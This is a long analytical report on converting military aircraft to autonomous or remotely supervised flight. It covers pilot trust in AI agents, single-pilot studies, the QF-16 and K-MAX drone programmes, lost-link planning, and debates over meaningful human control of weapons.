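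In a similar live-flight experiment, funded by the Air Force Test Pilot School, nine evaluation pilots managed a mission while monitoring an agent in nine combat scenarios. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload. These measures were consistent with the pilots' answers on standard trust questionnaires, so they look useful as indicators of trust that a computer can read during a flight. They could not show whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount, because a pilot who hardly looks at the agent may be careless or may have correctly judged that it is reliable.

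Answering that question requires an estimate of how good the agent is. SoarTech, which led the first phase of ACE's trust research, used a definition from earlier work by Okamura and Yamada. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) sets it out with three probabilities: that the agent will succeed at a task (P_auto), that the pilot would succeed manually (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chances (P_trust).

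Overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

Undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would succeed 90 percent of the time and the agent 80 percent. A pilot who believes the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time will leave it in control when taking over would be better. The pilot's chance of success, P_man, also changes during a flight. If the pilot has spent the last minute on the radio and has lost track of the opponent, P_man might fall to 70 percent, and the agent should then stay in control. Applying the definition in flight therefore means estimating the chances of both the agent and a distracted human every few seconds.

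Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes the next aim as matching the pilot's trust to what the dogfighting software can do. SoarTech tried this in virtual reality with three cues in the pilot's view: whether the agent's own position was rated offensive, neutral or defensive, the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of coming manoeuvres. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably, and the manoeuvre warning was not working fully when pilots tried it. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow, so the designers had to slow the display down.

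*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded by ACE, reports the most encouraging result. Pilots did mission-related tasks during live combat manoeuvres while agents appeared to control the aircraft, both with and without a system that helped the pilots divide their attention. With the system, they performed their tasks better, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the agents deserved it. Because the agents' control was simulated, the experiment could not fully test how pilots would react to a real agent's mistakes.

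Javorsek also proposed counting the flight hours between disengagements, much as self-driving car companies count miles. He argued that the Air Force had too few aircraft to collect enough hours and would have to convert whole squadrons of crewed jets into test aircraft. At the time it had one such test aircraft, the X-62A, so VENOM's six F-16s are a modest step in that direction. But a long run without disengagements may come from a good agent or from a pilot who has stopped checking.

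### Flying with a smaller crew

On larger aircraft, software could take over one pilot's work while another pilot monitors it. But the Air Force's first trials of smaller crews used no new automation. On 25 October 2022, a wing in Kansas flew a KC-46 tanker without a copilot, using one pilot and a boom operator, who normally guides the refuelling boom. The aim was to get tankers off an airfield quickly before an attack, or to let crews take turns on long flights, according to Air Mobility Command's *McConnell completes KC-46 flight with limited crew*.

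The crew completed a full mission, from preflight tasks through refuelling to landing. But an instructor pilot was aboard throughout as a safety observer, and a second tanker with a full crew of experts flew with them to help by radio. The boom operator left the cockpit to operate the boom, so the pilot did not have the operator's help there during refuelling. *KC-46 tanker test puts fuel boom operator, not copilot, in cockpit* (Air Force Times, 2022) reports that Air Mobility Command did not immediately say what the boom operator was allowed to do in the cockpit, so it is hard to know how much of the copilot's cross-checking remained.

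The Air Force then trained C-130J crews of one pilot and one loadmaster, who normally looks after the cargo. Umanzor Guzman reports in *19 AW explores limited aircrew operations with new syllabus* that the training took place only in a simulator and that the wing had no plans for a test flight. Captain Abigail Plunkett, who ran the training, said that loadmasters were learning to help the pilot, not to fly. The plan was for emergencies, but The War Zone's *Single Pilot C-130J Operations Being Explored By Air Force* noted that some people had questioned the safety of the KC-46 version.

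Merlin, the company working with GE on an AI pilot, wants software to do more of this work. Its research flights on the KC-135 tanker began in May 2024, and MacDill Air Force Base's *Future of air refueling* describes them as a way to reduce workload. A spokesperson said the company's job was "not to replace pilots", but FLYING's *U.S. Air Force, Merlin Partner for KC-135 Autonomous Flight Demo* reports that the KC-135 plan moves from reducing workload to reducing crew size.

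US Special Operations Command gave Merlin a C-130J contract worth up to $105 million in 2024 and ordered another $8.9 million of work in November 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*, says the next phase will test how crews interact with the system and how it responds to failures. Merlin still has to install the system on an aircraft and has not announced a date for flight demonstrations. The work starts with communications. A spokesperson told Airforce Technology that the software turns a controller's spoken instruction into text and carries out the change once the pilot agrees. The pilot's approval guards against some misheard instructions, but in a single-pilot cockpit there is no other pilot to object if the pilot approves a wrong one.

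Civil researchers have tested flying without a second pilot more thoroughly. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one airline pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two. In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator. A passenger fell ill on one flight, and two hydraulic systems failed on another. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report that all the pilots flying alone carried out the hydraulic checklist correctly. Many credited the aircraft's automation and said the same failure would have been much harder to handle on an older Airbus.

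But three of the nine rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10 during the hydraulic failure. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the failure and noticed only because another warning sounded. In the medical scenario, another chose to divert to a closed airport and discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning colleague. Automation had freed these pilots' attention, as its supporters say it does, but some errors lasted longer than they might have with a colleague present. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen. The "resting" pilots were also awake and knew someone would call them back, so the experiment probably made returning to work look easier than it would be.

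*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that flying with one pilot at the controls cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. It found no technology or procedure that fully replaces the cross-check between pilots. In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was incapacitated, and existing sensors are less accurate than a person sitting alongside. A pilot woken from sleep may also be groggy for up to 35 minutes. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners.

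These findings don't necessarily rule out smaller military crews, since an air force may accept a higher risk to save an aircraft from a missile attack. They are a stronger argument against using small crews routinely. The pilot of a transport flying low near an enemy also has less time to react than the pilot of an airliner in cruise.

### What helps a monitor

Some experimental evidence supports displays of intent. Taylor cites a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which people judged a system more accurately when they could see its confidence change than when they knew only its overall reliability. In a review of military automation, USAARL also emphasises showing pilots what the system will do in the near future. A display can cause harm if it is wrong or distracting, and sometimes it needs to lower the pilot's trust in the software. Displays help least when an agent changes its plan several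 times a second.

Designers can give pilots more time by starting manoeuvres further apart, warning earlier, or defining exactly when to take over. The A350 crews called for help more consistently when the criteria were clear. When the hydraulics failed, the procedure required the lone pilot to call the colleague back, and most did so immediately. In the medical scenario, where the criteria were vague, the timing varied widely. Many pilots also said they would hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without a good reason. But extra time helps only if people use it as planned. After the hydraulic failure, six of the nine returning pilots began helping before the end of the 15 minutes meant for recovering from sleep.

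Practicing takeovers also seems to help. In the driving studies, people who had already taken over once in an experiment responded faster the next time. Rutten and colleagues recommend regular simulator training in which the lone pilot's shift ends unexpectedly. Casner's results suggest such training should cover navigation and diagnosing failures as well as handling the controls.

Drivers also took over more slowly when they were busy with a handheld device or another visual task, which is a good reason to limit a monitor's other work. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which parts of a dogfight, such as particular distances and positions, demand the most from a pilot while an agent flies. A cockpit could hold back less urgent tasks during those parts. But strict limits would defeat the purpose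 of an operational conversion, because the pilot is supposed to be managing the mission. Systems that direct the pilot's attention, like the one Smith and Schnell tested, are a compromise.

Reducing the need for intervention may be better still. Coogan, Feigh and their colleagues at Georgia Tech used a flight simulator to study 27 people working with AI pilots of differing ability. In a related experiment by the same group, aircraft suffered less damage when the AI pilot avoided enemy ships by itself than when a person had to step in, although the missions took longer. By Bainbridge's argument, people who step in less often would also get less practice for when the AI pilot fails.

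Software can restore part of the cross-check by prompting a pilot to reconsider an action, such as shutting down an engine, before it becomes irreversible. This works only for errors the software's designers anticipated. Rutten and colleagues point out that a copilot can notice the pilot sweating, changing colour or making illogical inputs, and ask what is wrong.

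## Supervising from the ground or from another aircraft

A supervisor on the ground receives all information and sends all orders over a data link, and so knows less about a flight than a pilot in the cockpit, who can feel a vibration or see a storm building ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *FATE Control Station Vehicle Control/Autopilot Simulation & Ground Testing Capabilities*, an undated description of a control station, distinguishes automatic, directed and manual flight. In automatic flight, the aircraft follows its plan. In directed flight, a person on the ground overrides automatic flight with orders such as "hold", "land" or "return to base". In manual flight, the person may work a stick and throttle.

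### How late an order can arrive

In continuous remote piloting the operator watches instruments, and often a camera picture, and moves the controls much as a pilot aboard would. Each correction depends on seeing the result of the last one, so delay does great harm. Suppose a jet is a distance x to one side of the runway centreline, and the operator steers it back at a speed proportional to that distance. With a total delay of τ seconds, the distance changes as

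dx/dt = −K x(t − τ)

The jet settles on the centreline only if K × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If K is 2 per second, a fairly brisk correction, the total delay τ has to stay below 0.79 seconds. The operator's reaction might take 0.3 seconds, which leaves about half a second for the picture to come down and the command to go up. With a longer delay, the jet swings further each time, because each correction arrives after the jet has already started moving the other way.

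A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly 0.24 seconds each way, so the link uses nearly all of the half second before any computer processes the picture. According to *MQ-9 Reaper Armed Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, US Air Force crews use direct radio links to launch and recover the Reaper and satellite links for the rest of the mission. The satellite delay helps explain this arrangement.

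An operator who commands by waypoint or task sees a map, the planned route, the aircraft's position and some information about its condition. The operator can change the destination or order a hold, as the RUC-60's operators did from 45 nautical miles away. Software aboard makes the second-by-second corrections, so an order can arrive much later without causing trouble. A helicopter flying at 100 knots towards a newly closed area 5 km ahead takes about 97 seconds to get there. If it needs ten seconds or so to stop, the order can take well over a minute to arrive. Such a delay is acceptable only while the software can deal with whatever happens in the meantime.

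An operator supervising several aircraft usually sees a summary of each and gives orders to one or to a group. Even with a fast link, an aircraft may have to wait for the operator's attention. If four aircraft need help at the same time and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits 90 seconds before the operator looks at it.

### The QF-16: a fighter flown from a control room

The QF-16 target, a retired F-16 that can fly with or without a pilot, combines all of these arrangements. Its controllers at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida work in the facilities once used to control the older QF-4. Aviation Today (2014) describes a console with a control stick and missions up to 120 nautical miles out over the Gulf of Mexico. A line of antennas along the coast carries the signals (Alvarez, *QF-16 drones provide live fire, joint training*). At Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, the Air Force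 uses a control system that the Army operates.

One controller can fly up to four QF-16s at once, in precise formation, by watching computer displays. One person could not do this by flying each jet manually. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Brawn behind the QF-16 spearhead AF aerial target drone program*, the ground system keeps the jet on a set path in automatic control. The controller's work is therefore closer to supervision than to piloting.

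Take-off and landing used to demand the most from the people on the ground. Two of them landed each QF-4 by hand, one controlling the throttles and up-and-down movement while the other steered left and right, according to The War Zone's *Flying QF-16 ‘Zombie Vipers’ That Were Born To Die*. The QF-16 takes off and lands automatically, so nobody on the ground has to hand-fly the part of the flight that tolerates delay least. It did both on its first flight with an empty cockpit, on 19 September, with two test pilots in the control station (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Flies with Empty Cockpit*).

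People still prepare the jet before an uncrewed flight. In Tyndall Air Force Base's account of an early one, a pilot did the normal preflight checks, climbed out and locked the canopy from the outside. A controller on the opposite side of the base then took over. A pilot who had been in the cockpit therefore still judged whether the jet was fit to fly.

On most missions nobody fires a missile at the QF-16, and a safety pilot rides along while the remote pilot flies. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Einreinhofer, the target squadron's director of operations, told Alvarez this is because it is harder to avoid bad weather and deal with malfunctions without a pilot aboard.

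If controllers lose control of an empty QF-16, they can destroy it. The jet carries explosive charges near the middle of the fuselage for use when equipment fails or a damaged jet keeps flying, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Marks Final Delivery of Converted QF-16 Target Drone to USAF* (2025). The Air Force tested the design in August 2010 by blowing up a real F-16 on the ground. The explosion split the jet in two between the cockpit and the wings, as King reports in *Destructive F-16 test makes strides toward new drone's development*. Engineers also used the test to find out how far debris would spread. The range's safety rules require such a system before the jet may fly uncrewed.

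Air Force descriptions focus on this last resort and give little detail about what the QF-16 does in the first minutes after its link fails. The QF-4 carried a charge to destroy it if it left its pre-approved flight plan, according to an Air Force release in Milcom Monitor Post's *Unmanned drone crashes at Tyndall* (2013). A planner decided before take-off where the drone could fly, and the operators decided during the flight whether to use the charge. They once destroyed a QF-4 over the Gulf "for safety considerations" as it returned from a routine mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-4 Doesn't Make It Home*.

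The charge is itself a danger. When another QF-4 crashed on take-off in July 2013, officials did not know whether its charge was still live, so they closed the nearby highway. The battery that powered the charge would take up to 24 hours to run down. A destruct system makes sense for a target over the sea, but it would be a poor choice for a Black Hawk that loses its link above a town or with a patient aboard.

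Boeing delivered the 127th and last QF-16 in late 2025. The Air Force has no suitable replacement, so it has since asked industry for proposals to keep up to 90 of them flying until at least 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Full-Scale Aerial Target*. In August 2026 the service was looking for new targets that could imitate anything from stealth fighters to small drones, as Peck (2026) reports in *US Air Force looks to acquire target drones that can mimic stealth jets*.

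### The K-MAX in Afghanistan

The Marine Corps wanted an uncrewed cargo helicopter because roadside bombs were making supply convoys slow and dangerous. *Business Case Analysis of Cargo Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Capability* (Peterson and Staley, 2011) describes a 30-vehicle convoy that took 54 hours and lost three vehicles to bombs. The Marines were mainly interested in an aircraft that would follow GPS waypoints by itself on the way and that someone could control remotely at the delivery site.

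Lockheed Martin met the need by converting the K-MAX, a helicopter that Kaman had designed for logging. On 17 December 2011 one carried about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies to Combat Outpost Payne. The Marines had planned a six-month trial but kept extending it. Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014) reports more than 1,950 sorties, 2,150 flight hours and 4.5 million pounds of cargo. That averages about 2,300 pounds a sortie, well below the 6,000 pounds the helicopter could lift. Lockheed Martin (2014) gives the same cargo weight but refers to "thousands" of delivery missions, which is hard to reconcile with the sortie count.

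The operators used a rugged laptop and a video game controller, according to *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, an account of the deployment's first six months from NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft-buying command. In that period the Marines flew only at night. The K-MAX still needed a pilot to start it up and shut it down, so between missions a pilot climbed in, stopped the engine for refuelling and loading, and started it again. This turnaround took about 20 minutes, then six or seven once the detachment had permission to hook up cargo while the helicopter hovered.

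Major Kyle O'Connor, who led the detachment, thought the control screen was too simple. Its designers had intended it for an untrained Marine, but its users were highly trained and could have handled much more control. The detachment kept the simple version because it wanted to test the concept as written. It also complained that it had no remote switch to turn the helicopter off.

On 5 June 2013 a K-MAX crashed while delivering rations to an outpost in Helmand province. A Marine spokesman said at first that it had been flying to a set location without input from a pilot (Roth, 2013, *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan*). The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) concluded that this ruled out pilot error, but the military investigation found otherwise.

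*Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) describes the crash using the investigators' report. The operators expected a 15-mile-per-hour headwind near the landing zone, but the helicopter met a tailwind, and the 2,000-pound load beneath it began to swing. They tried to turn the helicopter into the wind, but the swinging grew worse until the $11.1 million aircraft hit the ground and its tail caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

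Investigators judged the crash preventable and blamed both the operators, for intervening too late, and the software. According to UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, the helicopter could not recover by itself because of its "insufficient programming" and "required human intervention". The job was badly divided, because the software had control in a situation it could not handle while the operators who could have handled it were watching from Camp Bastion.

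The published extracts do not describe the operators' screens in detail, but the recommendations give a good idea of what they showed. Investigators wanted crews to watch the helicopter's pitch and the weight of the load throughout the delivery, and to use "all available indications" to point the helicopter into the wind. So the operators apparently had readings that could have revealed the problem, though they could not feel the load dragging the helicopter about. People on the ground near the landing zone had a better view, and investigators said they should have sent an updated weather report and warned Camp Bastion that the helicopter was out of control.

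There was probably some time to act. Assuming a 20-metre line, the load would take about nine seconds to swing out and back, since the period of a pendulum is 2π√(length/g). A swing that builds up over several cycles would therefore take perhaps half a minute to become dangerous. An operator who recognises the swing at once has ample time to respond, but one who waits for a radio call from the landing zone could use up most of that half-minute.

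The Marines had originally wanted remote control at the delivery site, where wind, dust and people make a flight least predictable. By the night of the crash, the K-MAX was flying that part of the delivery automatically, and its operators had become monitors in the phase where they were most needed. A Marine spokesman later said new procedures had addressed all the findings.

### A soldier with a tablet

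The K-MAX screen was meant for an untrained Marine, and in August 2025 Sikorsky tried the same idea on its optionally piloted Black Hawk. The National Guard sergeant who commanded the 70-mile mission described earlier had less than an hour's training. He commanded the first mission from a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron. Lockheed Martin reports that after soldiers unloaded the cargo, he had the helicopter fly racetrack patterns over the lake while soldiers aboard made two parachute drops at different heights.

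During the Michigan exercise, the helicopter also hovered by itself while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water tank for it to carry underneath, and it made six more hovering pick-ups of rocket launch tubes. In a simulated medical evacuation, a soldier on board commanded the helicopter, which landed at an unprepared site to transfer a patient to a crewed Black Hawk.

The soldier decided where the helicopter should go, what pattern it should fly and when to make the drops. The software turned those decisions into flight commands and held the hover. Soldiers who need supplies may well know better than a distant pilot where to put them. An hour is enough for them to learn the tablet, but not to learn how a load behaves in a tailwind or when a landing zone has become too dusty to use. Either the software must make those judgments or somebody with more training must be watching.

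Lockheed Martin does not mention any malfunction, bad weather or cancelled landing during the exercise, so the trial is good evidence that a novice can direct the helicopter in normal conditions but almost no evidence that one could do so when such problems occur. The company says one of the pick-ups took place "without pilot intervention", which does not make clear whether pilots were aboard.

Sikorsky has since used a tablet to fly the Army's H-60Mx as well. A photograph in Weitering (2026), *U.S. Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*, shows one of its operators doing so. When the Army received the helicopter in March 2026, it planned to test how well people could control it from the ground, according to the Pentagon's announcement.

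### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can manage with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = (time an aircraft can be left alone ÷ time spent attending to it) + 1

If a cargo helicopter can fly for nine minutes between orders and each order takes one minute, the supervisor can handle nine others before the first needs attention again, for a fan-out of 10. Near a landing zone, the same helicopter might need two minutes of attention for every minute it can be left alone. The fan-out is then 1.5, so the supervisor can manage only one helicopter, and schedulers have to stagger the helicopters' arrivals.

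The formula overestimates fan-out because it leaves out the time a supervisor needs to work out what an aircraft has been doing. If that adds a minute to each visit, the fan-out of 10 falls to 5.5. The formula also assumes the supervisor notices at once when an aircraft needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such delays to a simulation and found that the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control fell by as much as 67 percent. Most of the drop came from operators not realising an aircraft was waiting for them.

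The QF-16's limit of four jets per controller is a useful check from real flying, but those jets follow set paths over a closed range, and a controller can monitor jets in formation largely as a group. Supervising four cargo helicopters flying to four different villages would be harder.

A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft also has a jet to fly. Suppose the pilot can spend 40 percent of the time supervising, or four minutes in each ten-minute cycle. That is enough for four of the undemanding aircraft in the example above, instead of ten. In combat, each aircraft might need 30 seconds of attention for every 30 seconds alone. A full-time supervisor could then manage two, but the pilot could not properly manage even one. To direct several, the pilot would have to give broader orders, such as to guard an area, and leave the aircraft alone for longer.

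Recent studies of fighter pilots test parts of this estimate but not the number of drones it produces. The four-drone simulation set that number in advance. Its pilots kept trusting a drone that made mistakes. This is a problem for the formula because the faulty drone can safely be left alone for less time than the others, and a pilot who trusts all four equally may not return to it soon enough. The Test Pilot School's measurements of how much pilots looked over at an agent could supply realistic values for the formula.

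One person could supervise more aircraft if each avoided threats by itself, as the AI pilot did in one of Georgia Tech's experiments, because each would need less attention. Flights with real jets have started with fewer aircraft per person. General Atomics announced in 2025 that the pilot of an F-22 had used a tablet to command one of the company's MQ-20 drones over Nevada.

### When the link fails

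A lost link is the loss of the data connection between an uncrewed aircraft and its operator. The Queen Bee that flew out of HMAS *Australia*'s control in 1936 had no useful procedure for this. A modern converted aircraft needs one before take-off, because nobody can send it new commands once the link is lost.

Radio contact can drop for a few seconds when a helicopter passes behind a hill, so a planner sets how long the aircraft waits before treating the link as lost. At 100 knots, the helicopter flies about 500 metres during a ten-second wait. A shorter wait would make it break off missions unnecessarily, but a longer one would let it continue further with something the operator might have wanted to stop.

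An aircraft that has lost its link can hold, by hovering or circling, in case the link comes back. Suppose a Black Hawk takes off with fuel for 150 minutes and loses its link 50 minutes out. The flight home takes another 50, and the planner wants 20 minutes in reserve. The helicopter can hold for at most 30 minutes, and holding that long leaves no spare fuel for a detour. Climbing may restore contact. Over flat ground, a helicopter at 300 feet drops below the horizon of a ground-level antenna after about 21 nautical miles, and at 1,200 feet the distance doubles. But climbing also makes the helicopter easier for an enemy to see. The planner must weigh the chance of regaining the link against that danger, without knowing where the helicopter will be when the link is lost.

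If the link stays down, the aircraft can return to base. Air traffic controllers and friendly air-defence crews need to know its route home in advance, or they may mistake it for an intruder. The planner also has to choose between the outward route, which the aircraft has already flown safely, and a different one that avoids any enemy who saw it pass. Bad weather may also have closed in behind the aircraft, and a pilot aboard would consider this before turning round.

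Landing immediately is sensible when an engine is failing or fuel is low. The software can check a site's slope and look for obstacles, but the planner must decide beforehand which areas are acceptable, and a field that was empty in the morning may hold a market by noon. In hostile territory, the planner must also decide whether landing and losing the helicopter to the enemy would be worse than risking a longer flight.

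The remaining choice is to continue the mission. This can be the best choice for a cargo flight, especially if the enemy is jamming the link to stop supplies from getting through. Near Earth is designing the RUC-60 to operate without constant contact. A commander who authorises the aircraft to continue accepts that nobody will be able to cancel the delivery if the troops move or the landing zone comes under attack. For an armed aircraft, somebody must also decide beforehand whether an order to attack remains valid once the link is lost.

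A plan can combine these choices. For example, the helicopter might hold for five minutes, then continue if it is more than halfway to the outpost and otherwise go home. The halfway rule is easy to program, but it stands in for a judgment about how badly the outpost needs the cargo, which the planner may have made hours before take-off. An operator can revise the plan as the situation changes until the link fails, after which the helicopter acts on the last version it received.

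The planner must also decide what the helicopter does if contact returns. It could resume its old route automatically, or continue its lost-link plan until an operator gives a new order. Waiting is slower, but it gives the operator time to find out where the helicopter is and what has changed before sending it anywhere.

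## Who decides on the use of weapons

Software can fly an aircraft into position for an attack, but somebody still has to decide whether to attack. The American conversions have so far mostly avoided that problem. The X-62A used only simulated weapons in its mock dogfights. DARPA and the Air Force mention no live weapons in their accounts of VENOM's first flights, although any F-16C can carry them. The H-60Mx and the RUC-60 have flown as unarmed transports, and the QF-16 carries explosives only to destroy itself. China and Ukraine, however, have converted aircraft to attack ground targets.

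### An attack by a crewed fighter

Imagine an F-16 pilot searching a valley for a mobile missile launcher that intelligence analysts have reported there. The attack has six steps:

- detect: the pilot notices a warm vehicle in the picture from the jet's targeting camera;
- identify: the pilot decides that it is the launcher and not a lorry carrying pipes;
- check the rules: the pilot considers whether the law of war and the commander's rules of engagement allow an attack here and now;
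- arm: the pilot moves a switch that lets the weapon circuits work;
- release: the pilot presses a button and the bomb falls;
- abort: the pilot calls off the attack, which is possible until release and occasionally after it, because a pilot guiding a bomb with a laser can move the laser spot to empty ground.

Arming and releasing a weapon are physical actions that a machine can easily perform. Checking that the attack follows the rules takes the most judgment. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no instrument measures either. The law also requires attackers to stop if they learn that the target is not military, so the pilot has to keep checking until the bomb falls, and sometimes after that.

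The pilot of a crewed fighter shares these judgments with others. For a planned strike on a bunker, analysts identify the target, lawyers and commanders check the rules, and planners choose the bomb, perhaps days before take-off. The pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without ever seeing the bunker. A fair test of a conversion has to compare it with this arrangement rather than with a pilot who sees and decides everything.

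### What counts as meaningful control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns against weapons it considers inhumane, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy that called for such control over every individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out what this would involve in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They wrote that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its users should have accurate information about the result they want, the way the weapon works and the place where they will use it. Users should also be able to intervene in time, and someone should be accountable for what happens. A person who presses "fire" whenever a computer lights a lamp, without knowing what the lamp means, is in the loop but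 does not have meaningful control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

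In the valley, the commander wants to destroy the launcher but also has a strong reason not to kill villagers. If villagers gather around the launcher, a system that meets the tracking condition holds its fire, whether a pilot, an operator or a program notices them. A human who gives final approval but cannot see the villagers does not help the system meet the condition. The account can therefore accept some weapons that have no human in the loop and reject some that have one.

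Critics have long complained that "meaningful" is vague. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the vagueness helped the phrase spread, since governments that disagreed about what it meant could all support it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) against a standard so demanding that ordinary weapons would fail it. The tracking condition is clearer, but people can disagree about whose reasons count. A commander may want the launcher destroyed at once because it threatens other aircraft, while the pilot wants to wait until a bus has passed.

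Merel Ekelhof makes a different criticism in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that the debate concentrates too much on the last operator, because many people in the military's targeting process make decisions before anyone launches a weapon. This describes planned air strikes well, and it means that removing the pilot need not remove human control. But an analyst who makes a decision on Monday can't take account of a school that reopens on Tuesday. The later the facts can change, the more it matters that a person or a machine can still respond to them.

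### The same attack after a conversion

The table shows how the attack on the launcher would proceed under three kinds of conversion. It is based on the assumption that designers make the software wait for a person's consent before releasing a weapon whenever a person is available to give it.

| Step | Crewed fighter | Monitoring pilot aboard | Remote supervisor | One-way attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
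| Detect | Pilot | Software | Software | Planner before launch, or software in flight |
| Identify | Pilot and analysts | Software proposes, pilot confirms | Software proposes, supervisor confirms | Planner before launch, or software in flight |
| Check the rules | Pilot and commander | Pilot and commander | Supervisor and commander | Commander before launch |
| Arm | Pilot | Pilot | Supervisor | Ground crew or preset software |
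| Release | Pilot | Software, after the pilot consents | Software, after the supervisor consents | No separate step, because the aircraft is the weapon |
| Abort | Pilot | Pilot | Supervisor, while the link works | Nobody, unless the aircraft keeps a link |

When a pilot is aboard to monitor the software, it might draw a box around each vehicle it classifies as a launcher. If the pilot sees villagers beside one, he or she withholds consent and the aircraft does not drop a bomb. This arrangement can meet the tracking condition about as well as the crewed fighter does, and possibly better, because fatigue does not affect the software's search.

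Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on how well the pilot understands the boxes. Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 5 percent of lorries for launchers. These numbers are invented, but few commanders would call them poor. If the valley holds 2 launchers and 100 lorries, the software will box an average of 1.9 launchers and 5 lorries, so about 72 percent of the boxes will be around lorries. A pilot told only that the software is "95 percent accurate" will trust it far too much, but one who knows how common lorries are in the valley and has time to study each vehicle can correct most of the mistakes.

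Designers could instead let the software release a bomb unless the pilot objects. The pilot is then "on the loop", and silence counts as consent even if the pilot is busy on the radio. In a dogfight, a person may not have time to take over, so being able to veto the software could be worth very little. The earlier decision to switch on the agent against these opponents in this airspace then becomes the one that matters. That decision might be enough if someone has checked that the airspace contains only enemy aircraft.

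A remote supervisor is in no danger, so they can wait longer than the pilot for a clear picture, and they may be able to ask a lawyer in the same building. Reaper crews already decide on attacks from ground stations, so distance alone does not remove human control. However, a pilot flying over the valley might glimpse a line of people walking towards the launcher from outside the camera's view, and the supervisor could miss them.

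The supervisor's consent can also go out of date. If the bomb falls 40 seconds after consent, a bus travelling at 50 km/h has moved about 550 metres. Designers can make consent expire after a few seconds, or cancel it if the link drops, but then an enemy with a jammer can prevent the attack. Ukraine made the opposite choice in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each quadcopter could continue after losing its signal, pick out targets by computer vision and detonate on impact. A converted aircraft built this way would attack targets a person had chosen, but nobody could call off the attack once the link had failed.

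In a one-way attack, human control depends largely on whether the aircraft has a fixed target or has to look for one. An aircraft given the coordinates of a factory works much like a cruise missile. It easily meets the tracing condition, because a commander chose the factory and knows roughly what the explosion will do. The tracking condition is harder to meet, because nothing aboard responds to what happens at the factory after launch. A light aeroplane cruising at 170 km/h needs about seven hours to fly 1,200 km, so if it leaves late, an attack planned for an empty building at night could hit the morning shift.

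An aircraft that searches for its target takes over more of the judgment. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 40 km/h, a tank could have travelled just over 13 km in any direction, so the search area is a circle of about 560 square kilometres. The commander chose one formation, but the drones are now looking for any tank in that area, including tanks the commander never considered. They might find a vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender, and would have to recognise this to meet the tracking condition.

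An aircraft searching for targets is less likely to pick the wrong one if the target has a distinctive signal. By the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by detecting their emissions, which are much harder to confuse with civilian activity than the shape of a lorry. But the emissions don't show whether the enemy has put the radar next to a hospital. A fighter or transport converted for the same role could carry far more explosive than a small drone, so the danger to people nearby would be greater.

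### Aircraft already converted for attack

China's J-6 is a version of the MiG-19, a Soviet fighter of the 1950s. In September 2025 the Chinese air force displayed an uncrewed J-6 at an air show in Changchun. According to the board beside it, engineers had removed the gun and ejection seat, added automatic flight controls and terrain-matching navigation, and intended the jet for attack or for use as a training target. Satellite photographs taken over many years show rows of J-6s at airfields near Taiwan.

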